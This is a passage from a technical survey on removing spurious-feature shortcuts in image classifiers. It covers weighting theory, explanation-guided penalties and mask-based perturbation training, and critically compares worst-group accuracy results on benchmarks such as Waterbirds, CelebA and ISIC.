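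Most last-layer retraining falls somewhere between unlimited data and a perfect fit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this middle range for two classes of unequal size. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples, and π the rare class's share of the data. For squared error and Gaussian features, the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

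$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term, the ratio of the class sizes, is the usual choice of weight. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, that ratio is 4, but the correct weight is 7. The formula holds only for δ < 2π, which means there must be fewer than twice as many features as rare examples. Beyond that point, no weight equalizes the errors. If the same limit applied to groups, the 56 waterbirds on land could support at most 111 features, but a ResNet-50 has 2,048. This comparison is rough, because many of those features are redundant and the effective number is smaller.

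Where weighting works, it does better than subsampling, which discards data. For π = δ = 0.2 and class means two standard deviations from the midpoint, the paper's formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling. When the model can fit all the training data, subsampling does better.

### A core measurement that contains the spurious attribute

So far the core feature has been unaffected by the attribute. Suppose instead that waterbirds are naturally paler than landbirds, and that light reflected from water makes any bird look paler. The same paleness is then weaker evidence that a bird is a waterbird when the background is water than when it is land, so a good classifier has to take the background into account.

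Let y = +1 stand for a waterbird and a = +1 for a water background. The classifier sees a itself and a measurement of paleness:

$$m = y + 0.5a + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise with standard deviation } 0.5$$

One rule ignores the background and predicts "waterbird" when m is positive. For waterbirds on water, m averages 1.5, which is three standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is 99.9%. For waterbirds on land, m averages 0.5, one standard deviation above zero, and accuracy is 84.1%. Another rule subtracts 0.5a from m before checking the sign. The result averages 1 for waterbirds on either background, two standard deviations above zero, and accuracy is 97.7% in all four groups.

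| Training | Weight on a, relative to m | Accuracy, majority groups | Accuracy, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 95% agreement | +0.68 | 100.0% | 35.6% |
| Ideal mask over a | 0 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Balanced groups | −0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Both corrections greatly improve accuracy on the minority groups, but they no longer produce the same model, so zero sensitivity to a feature is not equivalent to equal accuracy across groups. A model can also have zero sensitivity without having been corrected. If label and background agreed in 89% of the training examples instead of 95%, ERM with squared error would assign zero weight to a without intervention, because the shortcut and the correction for reflected light would cancel out. Its attributions would show no reliance on a, but its minority accuracy would be 84.1%.

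The mask goes wrong here because its penalty measures how the score changes when a changes and m stays fixed, but in reality m changes too. When water replaces land, the score of the rule that ignores a rises by 1, while the score of the rule that subtracts 0.5a stays the same on average. The mask therefore penalizes the rule whose average score the background doesn't affect.

Some explanation feedback avoids this problem. Within one class, the mean of (m, a) differs between water and land images by (1, 2). If RR-ClArC uses that difference as its concept vector, its penalty is $(w_m + 2w_a)^2$, which is zero when $w_a = -0.5\,w_m$, the same rule that balanced groups produce. A concept vector from a linear classifier would point along a alone, since a reveals the background without noise, and the result would be the same as with the mask. Likewise, counterfactual images produce the right correction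 only if the generator changes the light on the bird along with the scenery.

Statisticians call a variable like *a* in the balanced data a *suppressor*: it doesn't help predict the label on its own, but it helps remove noise from another measurement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. One feature is the label plus noise, and the other is that same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the label perfectly, although the second is useless by itself.

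They then worked out what popular explanation methods output for the best possible classifier on a noisier version of this problem. Gradients assign importance to the suppressor, and so do tests that delete a feature or shuffle its values. A method that measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output assigns it none. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind ExMap's heatmaps, reduces to the weight vector in a linear model and so has the same flaw. According to Wilming and colleagues, explanation methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder. Someone who sees a highlighted background and marks it as irrelevant may be removing a shortcut, a useful correction, or both.

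### Removing a feature when examples are scarce

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can do harm even without noise. In the paper's setting, the core features z exactly determine both the target and the spurious feature s, so s adds no information. But there are fewer training examples than features, and training yields the smallest weights that fit the data.

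Their simplest example has a target of $2z_1 + 2z_2$ and a spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. There is one training example, with z = (1, 0), s = 1 and a target of 2. Without s, the smallest weights are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, with a squared sum of 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on s, which brings the sum down to 2. Substituting the definition of s, the two models predict

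$$\text{without } s:\; 2z_1 \qquad\qquad \text{with } s:\; 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The training example contains no information about $z_2$, whose true weight is 2. Removing s amounts to guessing 0 for that weight, and keeping s amounts to guessing α. Removal therefore makes the predictions worse when α is between 0 and 4, and better when α is outside that range. In general, removing s hurts a group when s relates to the target in the same way in the directions the training data misses as in the ones it covers, unless the model's weight on s is too large.

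Group labels can't reveal which case applies, because they describe only how s and the label occur together. Khani and Liang prove that for nearly any such pattern, even a perfectly balanced one, there are core features for which removal helps and others for which it hurts. Balancing doesn't guarantee a weight of zero here either. With S for the list of spurious values in the training set, Y for the list of targets and Z for the matrix of core features, the weight on s is

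$$\hat{w} = \frac{S^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Y}{1 + S^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}S}$$

Balanced groups make $S^{\top}Y$ zero, but the numerator also depends on the matrix between $S^{\top}$ and $Y$. In the linear case, balancing is therefore equivalent to an ideal penalty only when there is enough data, whereas the penalty sets the weight to zero however much data there is.

Khani and Liang also tested removal on CelebA. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled images to predict whether a person wears lipstick, both with and without a yes-or-no earrings label as input alongside the photograph.

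| Group | Share of images | With earrings label | Without earrings label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label improved the worst group by 26 points but left it 23 points behind the next-worst group. Part of that gap may exist because earrings were still visible in the photographs, so the network could keep using them. An ideal mask would also have covered the earrings.

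Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In a linear example with two spurious features, removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Similarly, the CelebA network's accuracy on people with earrings only fell from 37.0% when it received both hair colour and earrings to 33.3% without hair colour.

### Penalties that hold only at the training points

The linear model also hides the fact that a gradient penalty controls a curved function only at the training points. Suppose a watermark is either present ($x_2 = 1$) or absent ($x_2 = -1$) in every training image, and the model's score is

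$$f(x_2) = \frac{3x_2 - x_2^3}{2}$$

The slope is $(3 - 3x_2^2)/2$, which is zero at both values. A gradient penalty would therefore be zero on every training image, even though the score depends only on the watermark (+1 with it and −1 without it). The function rises only between the two values, where there are no images.

Heo and colleagues analyse this problem for a Gaussian process, a model that starts with a probability distribution over functions and narrows it using the training data. The functions have two inputs, the second of which is irrelevant. Each input has a length scale, the distance over which the output can change appreciably. The inverse square of the length scale follows a Gamma distribution with mean α/β, so a small α/β means smooth functions.

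Their Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is exactly zero at every training point. If $x_2$ then moves by δ, the output changes by

$$f(x + [0, \delta]) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big)$$

where Θ means "of this order, up to constants". The lower bound grows with δ and with α/β, so the way to make the function insensitive to the irrelevant input is to make α/β very small. In a neural network, the usual tool for that is weight decay, which smooths the function in the relevant directions as well. The proof assumes that the point lies much further than δ from every training example. Since the constants are unspecified, the theorem shows how the change scales rather than how large it must be. In Heo and colleagues' two-dimensional example, where the decision boundary still varied with the masked feature between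 training points, strong weight decay straightened it.

Their alternative is to perturb the pixels under the mask, keep the label, and train the model to be right on the altered image too, ideally on the worst alteration within some range. Theorem 2 bounds the remaining sensitivity:

$$\big| f(x + [0, \delta]) - f(x) \big| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance, along $x_2$, from any input to the nearest training point. C, which measures what the perturbations failed to cover, is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to the nearest one on which the trained model has a low loss. If the loss is low everywhere, C and the bound are both zero, even without smoothing. For this to happen in the watermark example, the perturbations would have to be large enough to change an image from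 one watermark value to the other.

Covering the space gets harder as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Proposition 1 of the same paper considers D irrelevant features that all equal the label exactly and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D + K} \;\text{ each}, \qquad\qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D + K}$$

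With D = 90 and K = 10, the 90 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.01, for a total of 0.9, while the relevant feature has a weight of 0.1. In a minority example, every irrelevant feature has the opposite sign to the label, so the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 times the label, and the model misclassifies it. The perturbations fail because averaging 90 independently perturbed features cancels most of the noise, leaving a noise variance of 1/90, well below the relevant feature's 1/10. To raise the relevant feature's weight to 0.9, the added noise would need a variance of 81.

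Heo and colleagues present this as a reason to combine perturbations with a gradient penalty. The proposition alone doesn't establish that. In a linear model, a gradient penalty of strength λ has the same effect as noise of variance λ, so a penalty with λ = 1 would be diluted in the same way. In practice, the two differ because λ can be arbitrarily large, while pixel values have a limited range.

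Searching for the worst perturbation avoids the dilution in this example. If each irrelevant feature can move by κ, the worst combination moves the score by κ times the sum of their absolute weights. This is 0.9κ however many features share that sum. In a deep network, nobody can find the worst combination exactly, and the search gets less reliable as the masked region grows.

### What carries over to deep networks

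The linear results apply most directly to methods that retrain only the last layer, since that layer is a linear model on fixed features. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (2024) derives the best achievable worst-group accuracy for reweighted and subsampled last layers when each group's features are Gaussian. Real features aren't Gaussian, but some predictions still hold. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on CelebA, the best weight for the rare class grew as the number of examples shrank, as their formula predicts.

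The assumption that core and spurious features are separable is much less likely to hold. A mask can separate them in the pixels, but a network's later layers usually mix them, and in natural photographs the background affects the light, scale and pose of the object in front of it. Waterbirds comes closer to full separation than most datasets because its makers pasted each bird onto a background without altering the bird.

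Heo and colleagues extend their argument about gradient penalties to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Even if the gradients on the irrelevant inputs are zero at every training point, the output can change in proportion to the size of the perturbation times the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay again limits this change. They have no such theorem for deeper networks, but their experiments on images also favour adding perturbations to the penalty.

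The linear analysis takes the features as given, and DFR similarly assumes that ERM has already learned the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls such assumptions tenuous. It studies XOR, a two-input task that no linear rule can solve, and proves that stochastic gradient descent favours the shortcut. If the network has barely learned the core feature, neither DFR nor a penalty on the spurious direction can supply it.

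## Results on benchmarks with many minority examples

Waterbirds has 240 minority images and CelebA's smallest group has 1,387, so both contain minority examples that group weights can emphasize. In tables published in 2026, methods that use group labels still have the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Methods based on concepts or heatmaps have come close, but they most clearly outperform group-label methods on tasks whose training data lack counterexamples.

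### Scores since 2019

On Waterbirds, ERM scored 60.0% and group DRO 90.5% in 2019, and JTT scored 86.7% in 2021. DFR beat all three in 2022. Controllable prompt tuning (CPT), a 2024 method that uses group labels to train a few extra inputs to a frozen network, has since reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, compare their own method, also called SAGE, with older ones. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

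| Method | Group labels, according to the paper | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
| DFR | Validation, also for retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | – |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
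| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Three of these methods work with image regions or concepts. MaskTune masks the regions a trained model relied on most, then trains the model further on the masked images so that it has to find other cues. DaC recombines regions of different images, and DISC blends in pictures of unstable concepts. CnC instead uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of some images together and pushes others apart. DaC comes within 0.6 points of DFR on Waterbirds but trails it by 6.4 on CelebA. The entry for DISC understates its use of group labels, since Wu and colleagues used them on Waterbirds to stabilize training.

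SAGE uses no explanations. It clusters the training images of each class by their features from CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, and teaches an image generator a new word for each cluster. It then uses the generator to double the training set, with the new images weighted towards the rare clusters. On Waterbirds, two clusters of only 25 images each showed birds on mismatched backgrounds. SAGE also generates a smaller set in which the clusters are equally common, to replace the group-balanced images that DFR needs to retrain the last layer.

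Most of the gain comes from retraining the last layer on that smaller, balanced set of generated images. Adding generated training images without retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary ERM model on the balanced set gave 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. These are the best results from three set sizes, and the other two gave 84.1% and 85.9% on Waterbirds. Choosing the best size would be hard without group labels.

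In the same experiment, DFR with real images and true group labels scored 89.7% on Waterbirds but 62.8% on CelebA, 25.5 points below DFR's CelebA entry in the table. Luo and colleagues credit the finer balance of their clusters for part of SAGE's advantage here. They also acknowledge fitting the last layer only once, without the repeated sampling and the penalty on large weights that the original DFR uses. The result is therefore poor evidence that generated images can outperform real images with true group labels.

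### Two versions of MetaShift

In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report higher scores for D2CP, a method that does use concepts. Their table also includes XRM, which infers groups from a biased model's behaviour.

| Method | Group labels, according to the paper | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
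| Group DRO | Yes | 86.5% | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| CPT | Yes | 93.5% | 92.0% | 83.2% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.6% |
| XRM | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| D2CP | No | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

"No" is a looser category here than "None" in the previous table. The JTT scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are those Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning with validation group labels. For D2CP, Zhao and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. If they measured that accuracy with true group labels, as is usual, D2CP also used group labels for validation.

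The MetaShift columns in the two tables report results on different tasks. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the training cats appear with sofas and beds, and the training dogs with benches and bikes. If each background appears with only one animal, the training set has no minority examples, which may be why DISC, DaC and SAGE all beat DFR on this version. It also has only 81 validation images, so DFR has very little data to retrain on.

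In the other version, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, but 196 cats are outdoors and 507 dogs are indoors. These counterexamples make up 31% of the 2,276 training images. With that many, D2CP scores two points above group DRO and one point below CPT.

### Copied baselines and independent runs

Gaps of one or two points in such tables mean little, because most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.5% in the original paper, 89.9% in the first table above and 86.5% in the second. This four-point spread for one algorithm is larger than SAGE's lead over DISC (0.8 points) or D2CP's lead over the best earlier method that Zhao and colleagues count as label-free (0.9 points).

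The networks also differ, since SAGE corrects a ResNet-50 and D2CP adapts a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Before any correction, the ERM baseline on CelebA scored 44.6% in the SAGE experiments and 67.4% in the D2CP experiments. D2CP therefore started almost 23 points higher on that dataset and finished six points ahead of SAGE.

Independent comparisons avoid some of these problems by running every method under the same conditions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. None of the algorithms uses feedback on explanations, so the study can't be used to rank explanation-guided correction against group-robust training, but it can be used to check the baselines.

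The main results assume that neither training nor validation images have attribute labels. Methods that need groups therefore treat each class as a group, and the settings for every method are chosen by accuracy on the worst class.

| Method, without attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (indoor/outdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% |
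| Group DRO, on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| DFR, on classes | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% |

DFR's high score on Waterbirds again benefits from the dataset's balanced validation set. The MetaShift results are more surprising, because plain ERM scores 82.1%, almost exactly what D2CP scores in the D2CP experiments, even though the group sizes are the same. JTT scores 82.6%, against 69.6% when Zhao and colleagues ran it. The smallest test group contains only 65 images, so one image changes its accuracy by 1.5 points, but that doesn't explain the 13-point gap between the two JTT scores.

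Tuning probably explains some of it. *Change is Hard* compared several rules for when to stop training against an ideal rule that always picks the best worst-group accuracy. Relative to that ideal, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.6 points on CelebA and by 15.0 on average over six datasets. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered it by 5.0 and 1.8 points respectively. Networks pretrained on larger image collections also consistently did better on the worst group.

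Models in the study with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that in the class where false alarms are most common, a larger share of the positive predictions were wrong. That could be a serious drawback in medical diagnosis.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built on this study and asked whether the benchmarks agree with one another. Often they don't. DFR had the best published score on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings. To find out how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut, they compared an ERM model with one trained on group-balanced weights:

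$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{images, ERM model})}$$

K is high when balancing the groups makes the model much better at predicting the worst group's labels. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.18 for the indoor–outdoor version of MetaShift. Because balancing barely helps on MetaShift, methods have little shortcut learning to correct. The methods that Bell and colleagues ran also had similar scores on MetaShift, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points compared with 13.9 on CelebA, so CelebA is the most informative of the three benchmarks.

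### The same training with different labels

The D2CP experiments include a cleaner comparison that changes only the labels and keeps the training the same. D2CP first trains an image generator that describes each image with a list of concept tokens, each meant to represent one visual property. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from these tokens. D2CP takes the images that this classifier is most confident about and looks for the tokens that contribute most in both classes. It treats those tokens as spurious and uses them to give every training image a yes-or-no attribute label. This assumes that the shortcut is the strongest cue, so D2CP would label the core feature as spurious if that feature were stronger.

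In the second stage, one branch of the network predicts the class and another predicts the inferred attribute. D2CP takes the directions that the attribute classifier uses and projects them out of the class branch's features, much as P-ClArC projects out a concept. It also projects the class classifier's directions out of the attribute branch's features, and trains both branches with group DRO.

Zhao and colleagues ran this second stage with random attribute labels, labels from the concept tokens, and the true labels, keeping all other settings the same.

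| Attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| From concepts | 83.3% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| True | 90.4% | 89.8% | 92.8% |

The true labels gave the best results on all three datasets, though by only 1.1 points on CelebA. The concept labels did well there despite many errors. Only half of the 1,387 blond men received the right attribute label, but very few of the much more numerous blond women received the wrong one. As a result, about 70% of the images in the inferred group of blond men showed blond men, whereas men make up only 6% of all blond people in the training set.

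D2CP's headline scores of 90.8% and 91.8% depend on a second set of inferred labels, from XRM. With group DRO and no projection, the concept labels alone scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, and the XRM labels alone scored 86.3% and 84.6%. As with ExMap's heatmap clusters, explanations were about as good a source of groups as other signals from the model. Adding the projection to the concept labels raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CelebA but lowered it by 2.3 on Waterbirds. The projection helped on every dataset when the XRM labels were also used.

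### Keeping two heatmaps apart

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses attribute labels to produce explanations, whereas concept mining turns explanations into attribute labels. It trains two networks side by side, one to predict the class, such as the kind of bird, and the other to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background. The training objective penalizes the first network for relying on the same parts of the image as the second.

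The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the feature maps $A^k$ of a network's last convolutional layer. Each map shows where in the image a certain feature is active. With s for the score of the correct class or attribute and P for the number of positions in a map, the heatmap is

$$H = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad\qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

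A feature map therefore counts for more if the score depends strongly on it. After rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, eX2L minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{class}} + \lambda_c\, \ell_{\text{attribute}} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, S(H_{\text{class}}, H_{\text{attribute}})$$

where S measures how similar the two heatmaps are. The most successful version takes the average absolute difference between them and puts a minus sign in front. The attribute network's heatmap does the job of the masks in Ross and colleagues' method, but nobody has to draw it. To save computation, eX2L treats the weights $\alpha_k$ as fixed when it computes the penalty's gradient. Training still takes about twice as long as ERM.

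Each training image needs an attribute label, and the group DRO baseline had the same labels. Five other baselines had labels for the training environment instead, and ERM had neither kind of label. One of the five, DANN, trains a network to make its features uninformative about where an image came from. Medina and colleagues left out JTT and DFR because those methods train in two stages.

The eX2L experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits and Spawrious, a set of computer-generated photographs of dogs. In Spawrious, the model must recognise the breed, and the background is the spurious feature. In the one-to-one task, each breed has its own main training background, but some dogs of every breed share a common one. In the many-to-many task, each breed has two training backgrounds. Both tasks test the model on pairings of breed and background absent from training. The table gives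 worst-group accuracies with standard deviations over three runs.

| Task | ERM | DANN | Group DRO | eX2L, absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, altered | 23.7 ± 21.1% | 85.4 ± 0.8% | 86.0 ± 1.2% | 87.5 ± 0.6% |
| CelebA | 39.6 ± 2.6% | 80.9 ± 2.2% | 84.1 ± 0.6% | 82.6 ± 2.0% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 84.1 ± 2.0% | 87.6 ± 1.2% | 90.3 ± 1.0% | 88.1 ± 1.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 54.9 ± 2.5% | 55.4 ± 9.3% | 54.4 ± 1.4% | 66.3 ± 8.7% |

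The Waterbirds figures aren't comparable with those in the other tables, because Medina and colleagues changed the group proportions. Minority images make up 27% of one training environment and 36% of the other, instead of 5%. On CelebA, a version of eX2L that uses cosine similarity matched group DRO at 84.1%. Hair and gender cues occupy much of the same area in CelebA photographs, so a strict penalty on overlap can also suppress useful evidence.

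With the same labels, group DRO did about as well as eX2L's heatmap penalty when the training data contained counterexamples. It was ahead on the easy Spawrious task, where the breeds share a background in training, so the model can learn that background need not determine breed. eX2L was clearly ahead only on the hard task, where it beat DANN, the best baseline that Medina and colleagues ran, by 10.9 points. The breed–background pairs in that test have no training images, so group DRO has nothing to upweight, but the penalty can still discourage the network from using the background.

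Even that result is uncertain, because both methods varied so much between runs that the difference of 10.9 points has a standard error of about 7.4. The five versions of eX2L, which differ only in how they measure similarity, scored between 38.0% and 66.3%, and their mean of 53.8% is slightly below ERM's score. However, the two best versions had tied for first in a preliminary test on Waterbirds, so someone could have chosen them in advance.

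The penalty also depends on balanced groups. In the preliminary test, Medina and colleagues tried 11 similarity measures on Waterbirds, each with ordinary sampling and with equal sampling from every group. Worst-group accuracy on the validation set was 16% to 53% with ordinary sampling and 80% to 86% with balanced groups. They report no model with balanced groups and no penalty, so we don't know how much the heatmaps add to balancing alone. When they repeated the hard Spawrious task with ConvNeXt, a more modern network, eX2L's lead over group DRO shrank from 11.9 points to 2.8.

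## Experiments that mark irrelevant image regions

People or programs can also mark the pixels a model should ignore, without training a second network to find them. Most experiments of this kind use training sets in which the shortcut always predicts the correct label, the setting where group weights help least.

### Decoy-MNIST, plants and skin lesions

Decoy-MNIST adds a shortcut to images of handwritten digits. In the original version, each image has a grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit during training but is random at test time. Heo and colleagues found that methods using masks all did equally well on this version, so they made a harder one in which a coloured decoy fills half the image and the mask covers that half. In their validation and test images, the colour belongs to a different digit, so a model that relies on it gets every image wrong.

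The plant dataset contains images of leaves that a model must classify as healthy or infected with leaf spot. Earlier work found that standard models relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaves. The mask covers this background. Heo and colleagues had no test images from outside the laboratory, so they filled the background of ordinary test images with a single average colour.

ISIC is a collection of skin lesion photographs. The shortcut is a coloured patch stuck beside about half of the benign lesions.

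| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | about 9,686 | about 9,686 |
| Malignant | 2,282 | 0 |

No malignant lesion in the training or test data has a patch, so one of the four groups is empty. That leaves no images in the group to upweight, and worst-group accuracy covers only the other three groups. A model that would call every patched cancer benign could therefore still get a high score. Worst-group accuracy does detect a related error, where the model treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer and misclassifies benign lesions without one.

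### Perturbing the marked pixels

The perturbation-based training that Heo and colleagues propose has this objective, with $m_i$ for the mask of image i:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_i + \epsilon \odot m_i), y_i\big)\Big]$$

Each marked pixel can change by up to κ. Finding the most harmful combination of changes exactly is impractical, so they tried three substitutes:

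- *Random noise* averages the loss over random changes to the marked pixels.
- *Adversarial search* takes seven gradient steps towards a harmful change, which may miss the worst one.
- *Interval bounds* compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every score that the allowed changes could produce. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. This works only for small networks.

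They also combined the last two with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, over three runs.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1% / 10.5% | 71.3% / 54.8% | 77.3% / 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.1% / 28.1% | 74.2% / 58.0% | 66.6% / 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% / 46.2% | 72.4% / 68.2% | 76.4% / 60.2% |
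| CDEP | 14.5% / 10.0% | 67.9% / 54.2% | 73.4% / 60.9% |
| Random noise | 29.5% / 19.5% | 76.3% / 64.5% | 77.1% / 55.2% |
| Adversarial search | 67.6% / 51.4% | 79.8% / 78.5% | 78.7% / 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% / 47.6% | 76.6% / 73.8% | 75.1% / 64.2% |
| Search + penalty | 96.9% / 95.8% | 79.4% / 76.7% | 79.6% / 67.5% |
| Bounds + penalty | 96.9% / 95.0% | 81.7% / 80.1% | 78.4% / 65.2% |

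The combinations made the biggest difference on decoy-MNIST, where half the pixels are irrelevant. To explain this, Heo and colleagues measured the trained models' gradients. The gradient penalty reduced the median gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had apparently made the model less sensitive to both. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was much larger (6.7) but only 5% of the digit's. Combining the two methods made both the decoy's gradient and its ratio to the digit's gradient small.

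The gains on the other datasets are smaller. On plants, adding the penalty to adversarial search slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The plant test also favours any method that makes the model rely less on the background, because the test images have no background. CDEP did poorly, possibly because Heo and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, whereas Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained one for skin lesions.

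Compared with ERM, training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty, 3.5 times with bounds and the penalty, and 7 times with search and the penalty.

### The labels that group DRO received

Heo and colleagues included group DRO in their comparison but called this unfair to it, because a mask for every image is richer supervision than a group label. On two of the three datasets, the paper also defines the groups by class, using the ten digits for decoy-MNIST and the two classes for plants. If group DRO trained on these groups, it received no labels for the shortcuts, which were the decoy in decoy-MNIST and the background in plants.

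The group DRO result on decoy-MNIST is also suspect. The ten digits are about equally common, so upweighting the worst one shouldn't raise average accuracy from 15.1% to 64.1%. Another table in the paper lists the same figures, including the standard deviations, for the gradient penalty with λ = 10, so one of the entries is probably a copying error.

That leaves ISIC, where the groups did distinguish images with patches from those without. The accuracies for each group are:

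| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Search + penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

Search with the penalty has a worst-group accuracy of 67.5%, nine points above group DRO. But group DRO's accuracy varied so much across its three runs that the difference has a standard error of about six points.

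Every method in this table except group DRO did better on benign lesions with a patch than on those without. An ERM model classifies the patched images easily, so group DRO gives them little weight, which weakens the training signal that links the patch to the benign label. This may have reduced the network's reliance on the patch even though one group had no images.

The models trained with masks were still almost perfect on patched benign lesions. Heo and colleagues suggest that these images are easier anyway, because they show the lesions at a smaller scale. But when they covered the patches with the average colour, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for adversarial search and from 99.6% to 82.5% for bounds with the penalty. The models probably still relied on the patches, although the cover itself may have caused some of the drop and the results varied widely between runs.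 The paper gives no figures for ERM or group DRO on this test, so it is unclear whether masks reduced that reliance more than group labels did.

### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues return to penalizing gradients but extend the penalty beyond the training images. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), considers every image that differs from the original by a limited amount in the marked pixels. It penalizes the largest marked gradient among them:

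$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m_i \odot \nabla_x f(x_i + m_i \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

In the earlier watermark example, R4's penalty would be nonzero, because the slope is nonzero as soon as the input moves away from the two training values.

The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 samples random changes, Adv-R4 searches with gradient steps, and Cert-R4 uses interval bounds. Some of the paper's formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes nearby rather than how large it becomes. Penalizing only the change would not affect a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere, so the model could keep using the shortcut.

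The experiments use the original decoy-MNIST, which has a small patch in the corner of each image, so the figures aren't comparable with those in Heo and colleagues' table. Decoy-DERM similarly adds a patch to skin lesion images, and the patch's colour indicates the class. The table again gives average and worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Plants | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
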